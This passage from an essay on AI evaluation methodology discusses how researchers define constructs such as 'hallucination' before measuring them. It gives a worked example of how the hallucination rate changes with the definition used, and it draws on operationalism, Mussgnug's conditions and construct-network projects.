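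Wallach and colleagues address part of this problem. They warn against simply giving AI systems tests designed for humans, and they want the people affected to help write definitions. But they also say that busy readers can use the framework without talking to social scientists or anyone else, though they advise against this when the stakes are high. A developer who consults no one could fill in all four levels and still misunderstand the classroom.

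### Concepts that are still forming

It seems unreasonable to ask researchers to define a construct before they measure it when nobody yet understands it well, as with "hallucination". Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) note in *Rigor in AI* that researchers use the word for nonsense, factual errors, material absent from the model's input, material absent from its training data, and mixtures of these.

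Suppose a model summarises 100 news reports. In 12 summaries it adds something true that the report didn't mention, in 8 it repeats a mistake from the report, and in 5 it adds something false. The hallucination rate is 17 per cent if hallucination means adding material that wasn't in the report, 13 per cent if it means stating something false, and 5 per cent if it means both. Researchers don't have to agree on the best definition before they run the test, but readers can't interpret the result unless they know which one the researchers used.

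Researchers can therefore define a concept before measuring it, as long as they treat the definition as provisional. Bean and colleagues suggest that researchers who lack a consensus definition can at least say what doesn't count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. Wallach and colleagues expect people to revise a definition when they find that they can't measure it well or cheaply. Stating a definition doesn't guarantee that the score will measure what was defined, as Chollet's ARC puzzles showed, but it lets other people check whether it does.

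Mussgnug accepts that researchers in a new field may temporarily use a measure in place of the concept, as long as they do so in a limited, explicit and preliminary way. He bases this on Feest's account of early psychologists, and he thinks the practice could help people explore a poorly understood concept such as moral purity. He thinks it is less justified for poverty, which people understood and argued about long before anyone had an index of it.

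His conditions are sensible because equating a concept with its measure protects the measure from criticism, which was Gillies's objection to operationalism. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. By that definition, no one could say that the tests missed part of intelligence. Mussgnug contrasts this with development economics, where Amartya Sen and others challenged the practice of equating progress with national income. Their challenge allowed economists to consider other measures and poor people's own views.

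Some researchers hope to clarify AI's concepts by mapping how they relate. Salaudeen, Dorner and colleagues, in *AI Construct Lexis*, are building a network that links constructs such as reasoning and safety to the tests that measure them and the behaviour they should predict. Cronbach and Meehl recommended such networks for psychology. The project is still in development, and its demonstration version draws on papers from a single 2024 conference. A network built from published papers will show how researchers currently use their terms, including where they use one word for several things, but someone will still have to decide which uses to keep.
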